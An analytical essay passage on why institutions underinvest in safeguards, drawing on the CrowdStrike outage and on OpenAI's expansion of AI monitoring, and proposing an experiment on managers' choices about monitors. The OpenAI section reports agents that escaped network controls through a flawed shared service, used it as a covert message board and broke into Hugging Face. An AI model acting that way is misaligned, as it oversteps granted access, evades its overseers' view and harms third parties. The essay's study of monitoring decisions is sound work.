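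The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 is the clearest test of whether institutions punish a protector that harms them. CrowdStrike, whose software protects companies' computers from attack, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Aimone and colleagues cite research in which people felt more betrayed when whoever harmed them had a stronger duty to protect them, and other research in which betrayed customers sought revenge through complaints and bad reviews. A security company that crashes its customers' computers should provoke both reactions.

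Some customers did react that way. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike, claiming losses of about $500m. But most kept the software. CrowdStrike reported a gross retention rate of about 97% in the quarters that followed, meaning customers who left over the previous year had accounted for only about 3% of its recurring revenue.

Betrayal aversion evidently didn't decide what most of these companies did. It may have affected how they felt, but replacing security software on thousands of machines is expensive, many were still under contract, and CrowdStrike offered concessions to keep them. A rival's software could fail in the same way. The crash was also weak evidence of how well CrowdStrike detects attacks, and the company promised to release future updates in stages. Status quo bias or omission bias could also explain why customers stayed, since staying was the default, so the high retention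 rate doesn't prove good judgement.

The expense of switching also complicates the comparison with home users. A person who stops installing updates pays nothing that day, while a company that drops CrowdStrike has to buy and install a replacement. If home users had to pay $500 to avoid updates, most would probably keep installing them.

### What OpenAI knew before July 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring, which it had mainly used on coding agents, to its research workloads. The goal was to cover all work in which a model is connected to tools.

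A fall in price can't explain the expansion, because monitoring presumably cost about as much per run in August as in June. Cost could still have mattered before the break-in if OpenAI thought the danger was small. Suppose it would cost $20m a year to monitor research workloads, and doing so would prevent 60% of incidents that each cost $10bn. A company that put the yearly chance of such an incident at 0.1% would leave the monitors off, while one that put it at 1% would run them. (This ignores false stops.)

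OpenAI says that the network controls on its tests balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. This suggests that it underestimated the danger, and it may have made the same mistake about monitoring.

Yet the company already had some of the information. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in a shared software service. Around then, an internal team noticed one agent using the service as a message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still hadn't understood why the agents' messages to each other mattered.

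Individuals and institutions can both ignore a warning, but an institution can also fail to pass it on. One person who had watched the agents in May, answered the June alert and chosen which workloads to monitor would have had a much better chance of seeing the pattern. Those jobs were divided among several teams, and each could have reasoned well about what it knew. Such a failure can happen without bias, so training people to avoid bias wouldn't prevent the next one. OpenAI's plan to name the teams that must help respond to an incident might prevent it.

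Fear of blame is harder to rule out. The public didn't hear about the July 5 alert, and the fixes OpenAI lists after it were mostly to the compromised service. The wider monitoring came after the break-in, which became public, as one would expect if the company responds to its audience. But the break-in was also much more serious than the earlier episodes, since it harmed another company, so it should have raised OpenAI's estimate of the danger by more. The evidence, the publicity and probably the regret came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

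On balance, failure to foresee the danger is the best explanation for the missing monitors, though cost probably contributed. Omission bias is also possible, but nothing in OpenAI's account points to it. However, OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders judge it, and a company can more easily admit that it didn't understand a threat than that it didn't want to pay for monitoring.

ITPro says that smaller companies are less likely to invest in their own AI safety mechanisms, which is another hint that cost matters. If dislike of acting were the main obstacle, small companies would have no obvious reason to invest less, though they may also have fewer people who understand the danger.

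### Are incentives enough?

Incentives alone can explain why institutions adopt too few safeguards. Even with a perfectly rational chief executive, a company will turn down some safeguards that would benefit society if it pays for false stops but escapes part of the damage from a disaster. The same is true if the company would lose customers to a faster rival, or if its departments vote without knowing which of them will gain. If we can already predict from the incentives that a safeguard will be missing, adding a bias to the explanation seems unnecessary.

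Institutions can also correct individual mistakes by hiring people to estimate the probabilities, running trials, and replacing managers whose gut reactions lose money. The carmakers who preferred belts to airbags and the companies that stayed with CrowdStrike behaved roughly as one would expect if they had compared costs. Someone who accepts this view would focus on changing who pays for accidents rather than how executives think about safeguards.

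However, a bias can be present even when incentives are enough to explain a decision, and it may stop a change in incentives from working. Suppose a law made the company in the earlier invented example pay for all the damage its AI system did. The shutdown mechanism would then be worth $23m a year to the company, but executives with a harm weight above 2.35 would still refuse it because of this bias.

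The way an institution makes decisions can also magnify its members' reluctance. Suppose five managers consider a monitor, and each has a 27% chance of refusing it, like the imagined physicians faced with the vaccine. If they decide independently and a majority is enough, they will approve the monitor 87% of the time. If all five must agree, they will approve it only 21% of the time, so the company will refuse it 79% of the time even though the managers are no more biased than before. Requiring unanimity would instead favour monitoring if all five had to agree before anyone could launch a system without a monitor.

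Leaders' biases probably matter most where the figures are vague. A preference for leaving things alone can't easily change the price of a monitoring system, but it can affect whether an executive thinks the chance of disaster is 0.3% or 1%, or whether an odd alert looks harmless. The resulting decision will look like an ordinary comparison of risks and expenses, even to the executive. Disagreements about airbags became easier to settle once NHTSA could compare the deaths airbags caused with the deaths they prevented. Nobody has comparable figures for AI shutdown mechanisms, so there is more room for bias.

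Both arguments are partly right, but for whole institutions the evidence for incentives is stronger. The evidence for bias comes from individuals, including doctors and people role-playing as managers. It shows that such people can be biased at work, but not how often their biases persist when an institution sets its budget.

### Testing the explanations on AI safeguards

No published study appears to have tested omission bias or betrayal aversion directly on decisions about AI safeguards. The closest studies examine other questions, such as whether people trust an algorithm with their investments or whether language models show a bias towards inaction. Any estimate of how much either bias contributes to reluctance towards AI monitors would therefore be a guess.

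The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could offer managers a monitor that is clearly better than no monitor, and tell them all the same rates of misses and false alarms. Some managers would get the monitor only if they chose to install it, while others would get it unless they stopped the installation. In some cases the monitor would fail by missing attacks, and in others it would cause the same amount of damage itself. The researchers could also vary the price and whether a board would learn who had made the decision.

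If 20% of managers refused a free monitor when their answers were anonymous, and 35% refused it when the board would see their names, fear of blame would account for about 15 percentage points of the refusals and cost for none. If the 20% fell to 5% when managers had to act to refuse, omission bias or status quo bias would explain most of the remaining reluctance. Testing a case where an existing monitor would lapse unless managers renewed it would help separate the two biases.

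To find out whether institutions differ from individuals, the researchers could then put the same managers into committees and give them a similar choice. If the committees refused more often than their members had when deciding alone, the researchers could check whether the voting rule was enough to explain the difference. They would still need companies' records to learn about cases in which nobody proposed a monitor, because in the experiment the researchers propose the safeguard themselves.
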